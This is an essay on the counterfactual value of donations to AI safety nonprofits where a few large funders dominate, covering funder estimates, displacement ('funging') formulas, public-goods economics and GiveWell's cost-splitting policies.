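# The counterfactual value of donations to AI safety when a few large funders dominate

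## Who funds AI safety and what counterfactual value means

AI safety is the field of research, training and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. AI companies and governments do part of this work. Much of the rest happens at nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous behavior, train new researchers or advise lawmakers, and these nonprofits depend largely on donations. Most of the donated money comes from a few large funders. By far the largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

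When someone gives $1,000 to an AI safety nonprofit, a much larger donor has probably already examined the nonprofit's budget and may respond to the gift. The effect of the $1,000 depends partly on the nonprofit and partly on that response.

### Counterfactual value, with a gift of $1,000

The counterfactual value of a donation is the difference between what happens with the donation and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so any figure is an estimate.

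Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to a small nonprofit with a planned budget of $500,000. The nonprofit would have paid its director and run its main study anyway, so the gift adds only what the nonprofit does with its next $1,000, perhaps buying extra computing time for a side experiment. It is therefore usually wrong to credit the gift with one five-hundredth of what the nonprofit achieves that year, which is the value of the average dollar. The next dollar, called the marginal dollar, is often worth a good deal less than the average one, though it is sometimes worth more if the nonprofit is just short of the money for an important hire.

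Now suppose that a large funder had planned to cover whatever the nonprofit could not raise elsewhere. Its staff notice the $1,000 donation and reduce their grant by $1,000. The nonprofit ends up with the same budget it would have had without the donation, and the side experiment never happens. The funder gives the $1,000 it saved to some other project. This is called funging, from "fungible". It happens when a large funder gives an organization less because someone else gave it more, and the freed money goes to another use. Funging can also be partial. If the funder cuts its grant by $600, the funging rate, written *f*, is 0.6. The nonprofit is then $400 better off, and $600 goes wherever the funder sends its spare money.

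The value of a displaced donation depends on where the funder spends the money it saves. Suppose a funder ranks its possible grants from best to worst and funds them in order until its budget runs out. Extra money lets it go slightly further down the list. The value per dollar of the worst grant it is willing to make is its funding bar, *b*, and a fully displaced $1,000 does good at roughly that rate. This may be less than the donor hoped for, but it is not zero, and if the donor picks worse grants than the funder does, displacement could even do more good than the donor's own choice would have.

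Coefficient Giving thinks about its own spending in much the same terms. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organization has historically tried to equalize marginal returns, moving money between its funds until an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of them. He also writes that many of its best grants were far above the bar because staff had to recruit a founder before there was anything to fund. With budgets rising, he wants more effort to go into cases like these and less into optimizing the last dollar. So *b* is an idealization, since a real funder has only a rough sense of its cutoff, which shifts with its budget.

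### The main funders

The figures below are rough estimates from mid-2026, in millions of dollars, and cover AI safety only. They are based on public grant lists, funders' announcements and, in one case, a job advertisement.

| Funder | Where the money comes from, or what the funder does | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises major donors and runs its own funds | 60 | 350 |
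| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors; fast grants | 10 | 10 |
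| Manifund | Open platform for public grants | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization; small, fast grants | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donations; grants of $5,000 to $200,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 554 | 1,793 |

The Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund each have only one yearly estimate, which appears in both columns. The rows also overlap. Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and three of the other funders or their backers supplied the first money for Lightcone Commons. The double counting is small compared with the totals, but there are fewer independent sources of money than rows.

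Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is lower than the $400 million in the table. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The table counts public grants from two of its funds, so the two figures probably use different definitions of AI safety. The zero for the OpenAI Foundation fits what is known of its early giving. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million in grants in December 2025, all to community organizations across the United States.

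On the table's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 (about 70% if its own figure of $351 million replaces the estimate) and will supply about 56% in 2026. An estimate from January 2025 put Good Ventures alone at more than 50% of philanthropic AI safety funding. That estimate is a minimum and covers Good Ventures rather than Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, so the three figures are not evidence that the share rose and then fell.

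The drop in Coefficient's share from 72% to 56% is uncertain because it depends on two rough projections. The $350 million for Longview doubles the roughly $177 million it appears to have moved in the first half of the year. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from a program that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 65%. If Longview is also counted only at its first-half total, the share is 73%, about the same as the original 72%.

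The combined share of the three largest funders is more stable, at 89% in both years, although the OpenAI Foundation replaces the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the third largest in 2026. A few funders therefore still dominate, but it is uncertain whether a single funder dominates in 2026 as one did in 2025. The number of people who make grant decisions is also small, and Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that it is 30 to 60 worldwide.

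### How the funding grew

Moskovitz and Tuna started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, grew into Open Philanthropy, which began funding AI safety in 2015. Berger recalls in his letter that the field was so small that the early money went mostly to training programs and new research centers, and that the grants felt highly speculative. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project of some students linked to Stanford. The project became MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, which had 5 fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time.

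The field briefly had another big donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave through a vehicle called the FTX Future Fund, and a number of nonprofits made plans around the grants it promised. FTX collapsed in 2022 amid fraud. As Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts, the collapse burned organizations that had banked on the money, and some grants faced clawback. (Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that its own primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which gives some idea of how far the money reaches.)

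After that the field depended on Good Ventures again, and in 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several categories of work. Organizations in those categories had to look for other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in its grant round around that time. It gave over $19 million, and funding gaps remained.

Total funding grew despite the narrowing. Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Technical research alone rose from $46 million to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants, after the team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approvals. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to distinguish itself from Good Ventures and attract other donors. Good Ventures still provided most of the more than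 $1 billion that the organization directed across all causes in 2025, with a little over $200 million coming from other donors.

Coefficient Giving's AI giving increased dramatically in 2026, though Berger had written in March that it might not if the staff put their time into starting new organizations. In August alone it committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

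Two of the reasons for this expansion matter to smaller donors. Coefficient's leaders think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they expect a wave of new philanthropic money that they want organizations to be ready for. They also say they are limited mainly by staff time. A funder short of staff can miss projects that are above its bar, whereas a shortage of money leads a funder to turn down projects it has judged to be below it.

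### New money from AI companies

The wave that Coefficient expects would come from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company, which was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. OpenAI expects the foundation to invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs, as the start of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The resilience funding is the part that overlaps with AI safety, and it is smaller so far. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions more than $130 million in grants that the staff were still finalizing.

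Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the larger prospect, and it has now gone public. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported for Fortune that the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the same price and total, and reports that trading began on November 19. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 on November 23.

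Charitable money could flow from the listing in three ways. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at that closing price, into a Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned company, and has announced no timetable for paying the money out. Its employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which Anthropic matches with up to three shares for every one, and the match might add another $53 billion. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put that pledge at about $38 billion; at the listing price it is worth $112 billion. The founders' pledge is the biggest of these sums and also the least certain, since Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

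Little of this can be sold or donated soon. Most employees face a lockup of up to 180 days after the listing, during which insiders may not sell. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' lockup runs for up to a year, though they may be able to sell some shares after about six months. Employees who put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later grants, have no deadline for passing the money on to working charities.

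How much will go to AI safety is unknown, and the largest forecasts cover all causes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that new American philanthropy will total roughly $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Even a small share of that would change the table of funders. If, for illustration, 5% of the employees' pledges and the company's matches went to AI safety over ten years, that would be around $380 million a year at a share price of $95, slightly more than Longview's projected total for 2026.

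Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that donors' dollars are worth more now than they will be later if a lot of money is about to reach the charities they care about. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point about its grantees, which need time to hire and plan. But Coefficient expects the new money too, and is lowering its funding bar today by spending faster in response. Some of the advantage of giving early may already be gone, at least for organizations that Coefficient is willing to fund.

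## How a donation can displace a large funder's grant

To work out what $1,000 will add, a donor has to estimate how the large funder will respond and what it will do with any money it saves. A short formula combines these estimates with the value of the nonprofit's own work.

### The formula

Suppose a donor gives one dollar to a nonprofit that a large funder also supports. The funder cuts its own grant by *f* dollars, where *f* is the funging rate, so the nonprofit ends up with 1 − *f* dollars more than it would have had. If each extra dollar does an amount of good *v*, this part of the gift is worth (1 − *f*) × *v*.

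The funder now has *f* dollars that it did not expect to have. When it spends them, it does good at roughly the rate of its funding bar, *b*. It may not spend them soon, though. Large foundations keep most of their money invested, and a grant that comes after advanced AI has already transformed the world cannot do much to make the transition safer. The formula therefore needs one more term, *s*, which is the share of the freed money that the funder spends in time to matter. The freed money is worth *f* × *s* × *b*, and the whole donation is worth:

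value per donated dollar = (1 − *f*) × *v* + *f* × *s* × *b*

The simplest unit of value is the good that one dollar does at the funder's bar, so *b* = 1. Suppose the nonprofit's next dollar does 1.5 times as much good as that (*v* = 1.5), and the funder cuts its grant by 80 cents for every dollar that others give (*f* = 0.8). A $1,000 donation then leaves the nonprofit with $200 more, which does as much good as $300 at the bar, and saves the funder $800. If the funder spends all of the $800 in time (*s* = 1), the donation is worth $1,100 at the bar, or 1.1 per dollar. If it spends only 55% in time (*s* = 0.55), the $800 counts as $440 and the donation is worth 0.74 per dollar. Without funging, the donation would be worth 1.5 per dollar, and *s* and *b* would not matter.

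The table gives the value per donated dollar for a few other cases, with *b* = 1 throughout.

| Funging rate | *v* = 1.5, *s* = 1 | *v* = 1.5, *s* = 0.55 | *v* = 0.5, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.12 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

In the last column, the nonprofit is only half as good as the funder's bar, so funging improves the result. In general, funging reduces the value of each donated dollar by *f* × (*v* − *s* × *b*), so it does harm only when the nonprofit's next dollar is worth more than a freed dollar.

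It is odd for a nonprofit well above the bar to have a high funging rate, because a funder that believed the nonprofit's next dollar was worth 1.5 would normally keep giving until the next dollar was no better than its other grants. At that point *v* equals *b*, and if the funder spends all its freed money in time, the donation is worth exactly 1 whatever the funging rate is. *v* can stay at 1.5 only if the donor knows something about the nonprofit that the funder does not, or if the funder is holding back for a reason unrelated to value, such as not wanting the nonprofit to depend on it. A later section covers how to estimate *v*.

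The value of *b* also depends on what the donor cares about. Coefficient Giving funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety, and Berger's letter describes the organization moving money between its funds. A dollar that Coefficient saves on an AI safety grant could therefore pay for malaria prevention. Donors who agree with Coefficient about the relative value of these causes lose nothing by this, but those who think AI safety is far more important should count any freed money that goes to other causes at much less than 1.

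### Why economic theory predicts full displacement

Economists studied this problem long before AI safety had much funding, in their work on public goods, which benefit everyone who cares about them no matter who pays. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved what is now called the neutrality theorem. In his model, people divide their income between their own consumption and gifts to a single public good, and they care about the total amount of that good but not about who paid for it. If income moves from one giver to another, the total does not change, even if the two have very different tastes.

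In the proof, each giver stops giving when another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as another dollar for the public good, so their consumption depends only on prices and the total size of the public good. They give the rest of their income. Adding up all the givers' budgets produces an equation that contains total income and the total size of the public good but no individual incomes. Total income therefore determines the size of the public good, and the division of income among givers has no effect.

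Suppose two donors, Ann and Bob, each give to a charity until what they have left equals the charity's total budget. Ann has $90 and gives $40, and Bob has $60 and gives $10, so the charity has $50 and each donor keeps $50. If $20 of income moves from Ann to Bob, Ann has $70 and gives $20, while Bob has $80 and gives $30. The charity still has $50 and each donor still keeps $50, because the change in their gifts cancels the transfer. If Ann is a large funder and Bob a small donor, it makes no difference to the charity which of them gives the $20.

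This works only if the transfer is small enough. Suppose that $30 moves from Bob to Ann instead. Bob now has $30, which is less than the charity has, so he stops giving. He would like to take money back out, but he cannot. Ann has $120, gives $60 and keeps $60, so the charity ends up with $60 instead of $50. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves the general version. Small transfers among givers change nothing, while larger ones change who gives and therefore change the total. A review of this literature, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019), gives the conditions. The transfer must be among people who already give, and all of them must keep giving afterward.

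A new donation is slightly different because it adds money instead of moving it around. In the model that Faias and colleagues use, a giver's preferred size for the public good depends on the sum of their own income and everyone else's gifts, so a dollar from a stranger affects that preference exactly as a dollar of extra income would. Suppose Ann is the charity's only donor and gives $45 of her $90. If a stranger gives the charity $10, she cuts her gift to $40 and the charity has $50. The funging rate is 0.5 because Ann would have given the charity half of any extra income.

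The same reasoning applies to a foundation, with its other grants in place of Ann's consumption. If the foundation would give a particular nonprofit only 3 cents of every extra dollar it had, it will cut its grant by 97 cents for each dollar that someone else gives the nonprofit. The more other things a funder has to spend money on, the closer *f* gets to 1. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a lot of funging from a funder with hundreds of grantees.

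Spreading donations over different nonprofits does not necessarily prevent displacement. Faias and colleagues describe Cornes and Itaya's extension to several public goods. Suppose one person gives only to charity A, another only to charity B, and a third to both. If income moves from A's supporter to B's, A's supporter gives less, B's supporter gives more, and the third person moves money from B to A until both totals return to their original levels. Coefficient is in the third person's position for much of the AI safety field. If small donors collectively prefer one of its grantees to another, Coefficient can offset that preference by shifting its own grants, whether or not it intends to.

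The theory also implies that *f* is low in some cases. It is zero for any nonprofit the funder would not have supported anyway, because there is no grant to cut. (A later section covers why funders decline some good organizations.) A funder also cannot cut a grant below zero. If it had planned to give $300,000 and outside donors unexpectedly give $500,000, it can withdraw at most $300,000, for a funging rate of at most 0.6.

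The neutrality theorem also assumes that givers know one another's incomes. Barbieri and Malueg let incomes be private information and find that crowding out can be less than, exactly or more than one-for-one. The last case could plausibly happen in philanthropy if a funder sees a successful fundraising campaign, concludes that the nonprofit has plenty of support, and cuts its grant by more than the campaign raised.

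### Why most donors do not behave this way

The neutrality theorem describes actual charity poorly. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if people care only about the total amount provided, the share who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows. In reality, many people of ordinary means give to charity.

Andreoni's explanation is that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) describes donors who care about both the size of the public good and the size of their own gift. Such a donor does not regard a stranger's dollar as a perfect substitute for their own, so if a stranger gives $100, they may reduce their gift by $20 rather than the full $100. Crowding out is then incomplete, and moving income from less altruistic people to more altruistic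 ones increases total donations.

Andreoni then tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, reported in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993). Students played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens to keep or put into a group fund. He designed the payoffs so that selfish players who understood the game would each put in three tokens, although everyone would do best if each put in six. In some sessions he in effect taxed each player two tokens and put them into the fund. The tax should have made no difference, since players could put in one token of their own instead of three.

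Players who were taxed two tokens reduced their own contributions, but not by enough to cancel the tax. Including the tax, they contributed 0.57 tokens more on average than players in the untaxed sessions, so they had offset 71.5% of it. In the last round with each set of partners, when cooperating could no longer encourage anyone else to cooperate, the offset rose to 84%. Field studies of government grants at the time had found much less crowding out, with Andreoni citing estimates of 28%, 13% and 5%.

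*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a later experiment that tested Warr's theorem more directly by redistributing income within groups without warning. The total given stayed the same, as Warr predicted, although individual players adjusted their gifts by less than the theory implies.

I don't expect these results to carry over to Coefficient Giving. Warm glow explains why ordinary donors do not cut back, but Coefficient employs people to compare the marginal value of grants, so it is about as close to the calculating donor in Warr's model as any real donor gets. The 5% to 28% in the field studies describes how people react to government grants, so it is a poor guide to how a professional funder reacts to small donors. If *f* is well below 1 for Coefficient, the reasons are probably practical. Its staff may not have time to recalculate a grant, it may have already committed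 the money for several years, or it may want other donors to share the cost, which the next section discusses.

### The 2021 argument about small donations

In 2021, members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, debated whether small donations still mattered. By then, donors had committed roughly $46 billion to the movement's causes and were giving away only about 1% of it a year. Many concluded that the billionaires would fund everything that needed money.

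Defenders of small donations used an argument similar to the one behind the formula. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy supported. Either the center has $1,000 more to spend, which does about as much good as the last $1,000 Open Philanthropy gave it, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less and spends the money on something else of similar value. Either way, the gift does about as much good as one of Open Philanthropy's marginal grants, and the donor doesn't have to do any research.

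The skeptics replied that a large funder probably does not try to spend a fixed budget, but might fund everything above a certain standard or everything its staff have time to evaluate. In either case it has already made all the grants it wants to make, so when a small donor saves it $1,000, it keeps the money. A small gift to a well-supported charity would in effect be a gift to the large funder, or even to Dustin Moskovitz personally.

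The defenders answered that a funder lowers its standard for grants as more money becomes available. Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give their money away, so more money must eventually mean more grants, and the bar drops slightly. Imagine that a cause can absorb $1 billion at 1,000 units of good per dollar, another $10 billion at 100 units, and another $100 billion at 10 units. Large donors with $10 billion would fund all of the 1,000-unit opportunities and most of the 100-unit ones. An extra $1 million from small donors would do 100 units of good per dollar, which is less than the large donors' average of 190 but the same as their last dollar.

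The defenders are right that a small gift doesn't enrich Moskovitz, as long as he and Tuna eventually give the money away. But their argument also assumes that a dollar in ten years is as good as a dollar today. In their own example, a large funder plans to give $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors give $1 billion in the first year. The funder can respond by giving $0.1 billion that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. The funging rate in the first year is 0.9, but over the ten years the cause still receives $11 billion instead of $10 billion. If advanced AI arrives at the end of the fifth year, though, the cause has received only $0.5 billion more by then, so half of the small donors' money came too late.

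The defenders' other weak point is the assumption that a nonprofit's next dollar does about as much good as its last one. This is reasonable for a charity that distributes bed nets, but a research group spends most of its money on salaries. If it has already hired everyone it wants and can manage, the next $100,000 may be worth far less than the previous $100,000. The skeptics made the related point that a shortage of staff at a funder can explain why it missed a new nonprofit, but not why it stopped at $2 million for a nonprofit it already knows well. The most likely explanation is that the funder did not think the next dollar was worth it.

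### Money that comes too late

A simple model from 2022 is meant to estimate how much of a displaced donation is lost in this way. In the model, a large funder will fully fund a good charity no matter what, so any small donation to the charity frees the same amount of the funder's money (*f* = 1). The funder spends the same amount every year until its money runs out after *T* years. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, arrives after *t* years, the funder will have spent a fraction *t*/*T* of its money by then, or all of it if *t* is greater than *T*. Money is assumed to be useless after AGI arrives, so *s* equals the fraction already spent. For example, if a funder needs 20 years to spend its money and AGI arrives in 8, *s* is 0.4.

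Neither number is known, so the model averages over a range of guesses for each. The guesses for *T* were for Open Philanthropy's global health money, with only about a 20% chance that Open Philanthropy would reach its goal of spending 8–10% of the relevant assets each year, since it seemed to have been spending 2–5%. The guesses for *t* came from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast at the time was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039. With these guesses, a displaced donation is worth 55% of its apparent value. If the chance of AGI is instead 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030, the donation is worth about 35%.

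At 55%, an undisplaced gift to a project worth 0.6, well below the funder's bar, does more good than a displaced gift to a project worth 1. Small donors therefore have a reason to consider projects below the bar even if they completely trust the funder's judgment.

The 55% estimate is probably too low for global health, and the model's author expected the real effect to be smaller. A funder would probably notice AGI coming and spend faster. Allowing for the possibility that change is slow enough for the funder to react raises the result by about 5 percentage points. The model also assumes that opportunities stay equally good every year and that investment returns only keep up with rising costs.

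The assumption that matters most for AI safety is that the funder spreads the freed dollar evenly over all its future spending. A funder with a fixed annual budget for AI safety would spend the dollar on its next grant within months, and *s* would be close to 1 however large its endowment. A funder that has already made every grant its staff had time to investigate would save the dollar and spend it last, and *s* could be close to zero. Coefficient's leaders say that staff time limits them more than money does, which puts Coefficient closer to the second case.

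However, Coefficient is spending faster in 2026, so displacement probably reduces a donation's value less than it did a year ago. Suppose, for illustration, that Moskovitz and Tuna have set aside $10 billion for AI safety and that AGI arrives in five years. At the 2025 rate of $351 million a year, the money would last about 28 years and *s* would be 0.18. At $1 billion a year, it would last 10 years and *s* would be 0.5. Faster spending also means funding worse grants, which lowers *b*, but even if *b* fell from 1 to 0.7, a fully displaced dollar would be worth 0.35 instead of 0.18.

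The illustration may be too optimistic. Coefficient's figures are commitments, some covering two or three years, so the money reaches researchers more slowly than the totals suggest. Research also takes time to become useful. If a grant funds a three-year project that starts a year before AGI, the full grant counts as spent, but most of the money pays for work done too late to matter.

### Estimating the funging rate

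The funging rate is hard to observe because it depends on the grant a funder would have made without the outside donation, and funders publish only the grants they did make. Checking whether grants fall when other donations rise does not reliably reveal the rate, since both tend to rise when a nonprofit is doing well. For example, if a nonprofit's donations and its Coefficient grant both double, the grant may still have been reduced by funging, since it might have tripled without the extra donations.

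Displacement can also take years to appear. A donation that arrives in the middle of a three-year grant usually doesn't change the grant at first. The nonprofit puts the money in its reserves, asks for less when the grant comes up for renewal, and the funder agrees. Anyone who looked only at the first year would estimate *f* at zero.

A $1,000 donation can reduce a large funder's grant by $1,000 on average, even if the funder rounds its grants to much larger amounts. Suppose a funder subtracts a nonprofit's other income from its grant and rounds the result to the nearest $50,000. Most $1,000 donations will not change the grant, but about one in fifty will reduce it by $50,000, so the average reduction is still $1,000. Small donations avoid this effect only if the funder ignores them altogether, including when it forecasts how much the nonprofit will raise next year.

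Funders also have a reason to keep their plans vague. If a funder announced that it would cover whatever a nonprofit failed to raise, other donors would have no reason to give, and the funder would end up paying for everything.

A funder's stated policies are still the best place to start when estimating *f*. A promise to fill whatever gap remains implies an *f* close to 1, while a promise to match other donations implies a negative *f*, at least up to the limit of the match. Open Philanthropy's leaders said for years that they were generally reluctant to provide most of a nonprofit's budget, though they sometimes provided 95%. Such reluctance implies an *f* somewhere in between.

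The page describing a particular grant can be more informative than the funder's general policy. If it shows that the funder subtracted expected donations from the budget to set the amount, *f* is high. If the grant pays for one project at a fixed price, a donation for the nonprofit's other work is much less likely to reduce the grant. Donors can also ask the nonprofit how much it requested, and whether it would have requested more if it had raised $50,000 less elsewhere. Its staff usually know the answer, although they have an interest in telling donors that donations don't reduce its grants.

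The most convincing evidence of displacement would come from sudden changes in funding that were unrelated to the quality of the nonprofits. The FTX collapse in 2022 was one such change. If Open Philanthropy gave more to nonprofits that had lost FTX money than to similar ones that had not, the difference would show how far it adjusts to other donors. Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 was another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than it had planned around that time, which suggests that funders in this field respond to each other, but this was a smaller funder reacting to a larger one. The end of the Anthropic lockup in spring 2027 could test whether a large funder reacts to other donors, because its date does not depend on how well any nonprofit is doing. Coefficient's next renewals will show whether it gives less to the nonprofits that Anthropic's employees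 choose.

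## How funders who agree divide the cost

A large funder's funging rate depends partly on its policy. When the funder and many smaller donors all want to support the same organization, the funder's rule for dividing the cost largely determines how much a small donation adds.

### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell faced this problem in 2014, while it was recommending grants to Good Ventures and advising individual donors. Its *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who both want to close the same charity's funding gap. Each would pay for all of it if necessary. If Alice learns that Bob plans to pay, she can spend her money on something else, and Bob can do the same to her. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

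Suppose the charity needs $100,000, and Alice and Bob have $100,000 each. Each thinks a dollar does 3 units of good at this charity and 2 units at their own second choice, and neither sees any value in the other's second choice. If both are willing to pay, they each give the charity $50,000 and send their remaining $50,000 to their second choice. If both wait too long, the charity closes and all the money goes to their second choices. The table shows the results in thousands of units, with Alice's figure before Bob's.

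| | Bob pays | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | 400, 400 | 300, 500 |
| Alice waits | 500, 300 | 200, 200 |

If Bob is going to pay, Alice does better by waiting (500 against 400). If Bob is going to wait, she does better by paying (300 against 200). So waiting is not always her best choice, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would be. Alice gains by convincing Bob that she won't pay, but if both donors try this, the charity may not get its $100,000. The charity gets the money in three of the four cells, and the donors' payoffs add up to 800 in each of those, so the donors are competing over who gets to direct the spare $100,000.

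GiveWell's ideal solution was for Alice and Bob to be honest with each other and each pay half. Two people can easily agree to that, but a foundation can't negotiate with every small donor who might give to a charity.

### GiveWell's policies for Good Ventures

In 2014 Good Ventures planned to give slightly more than GiveWell expected all individual donors combined to give. If it had waited until the end of the giving season, it could have topped up each charity to the exact total GiveWell recommended, and individuals' choices among those charities would have made no difference. GiveWell and Good Ventures agreed to announce the grants before the season began, so that a later gift would raise the charity's total for the year.

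One large donor created a problem by telling GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats a disease caused by parasitic worms. GiveWell thought the charity could use $6.3 million, while the donor would have gone up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift toward its target, it would have steered other donors away, and the charity would have received about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the giving season was over, the charity would have received about $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, so half of the gift displaced other donations, a funging rate of 0.5.

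In part II of the same post, GiveWell offered similar terms to any donor who disagreed with its targets and reported a gift. When it allocated the money that others had given it to regrant, it would raise the recipient's target by half of the gift. A donor who hid a gift could do better in the short run, because the gift would displace none of that money. GiveWell expected few people to bother hiding gifts, partly because it would eventually learn of them and include them in later targets.

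A year later it needed a general policy. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three: fill whatever gap individuals leave, match their gifts dollar for dollar, or commit in advance to a fixed share of the gap, which GiveWell called "splitting". GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016) describes a fourth, which came up in a call that year with the Penn State economist. Good Ventures could pay half of the gap at the start, see what individuals gave, and then fill half of whatever remained.

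Each policy's funging rate depends on what Good Ventures does when an individual gives one more dollar. The last column applies the displacement formula to a charity whose next dollar is worth 1.5 times the funder's bar, assuming the funder eventually spends any freed money.

| Policy | Good Ventures' response to $1 | *f* | Value of the $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the remaining gap | Gives $1 less | 1 | 1.0 |
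| Pay half, then fill half of the rest | Gives $0.50 less | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Pay a fixed share | No change | 0 | 1.5 |
| Match | Gives $1 more | −1 | 2.0 |

Filling the gap gets the best charities all the money they need, but it gives individuals an incentive to donate to something Good Ventures would never support. GiveWell thought most donors wouldn't notice this unprompted, and it didn't want a policy that appealed only to people who misunderstood it. Ali thought the incentive might not cause problems for a couple of years, but he expected donors to realize eventually that their gifts made no difference, much as players in laboratory games gradually adjust to their incentives. GiveWell was then moving tens of millions of dollars a year from individuals to its top charities and hoped to move much more, so it had a lot to lose if those donors left.

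Matching rewards individuals for giving to the matched charities. But it also gives them control of Good Ventures' money, and they may direct too much or too little of it to a charity. A matched dollar is worth 1.5 at the charity but would have been worth 1.0 in Good Ventures' other grants, so the match adds only 0.5. If the charity were no better than Good Ventures' other marginal grants, the match would add nothing.

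A fixed share gives individuals no reason to avoid or favor a charity, provided that the funder doesn't set the share by guessing what they will give. GiveWell chose this policy for 2015, except that Good Ventures would completely fill the most valuable gaps, which came to $24.9 million. GiveWell's rule was to recommend either that amount or half of a wider set of good gaps, whichever was greater. Half of the wider set was greater, at about $44.4 million.

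In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objects that half was an odd definition of a fair share, because Good Ventures was so much richer than GiveWell's other donors that its fair share was probably more than 80%. He also saw no reason to guard against donors who had not yet tried to take advantage of Good Ventures. GiveWell had already conceded that half was somewhat arbitrary and said this was deliberate, because a share based on a forecast of individual giving would have brought the bad incentives back. Both points seem right to me, since an arbitrary share protects incentives but leaves good work unfunded if it is too low.

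### When a fixed share still displaces donations

The zero in the table holds for only one year. Suppose a charity has a $1 million funding gap that carries over from year to year, and the large funder pays half of what remains each January. If an individual gives $100 in December, the gap in January is $100 smaller and the funder pays $50 less. The following January it pays $25 less. After the third January payment, the charity is only $12.50 better off than it would be without the gift.

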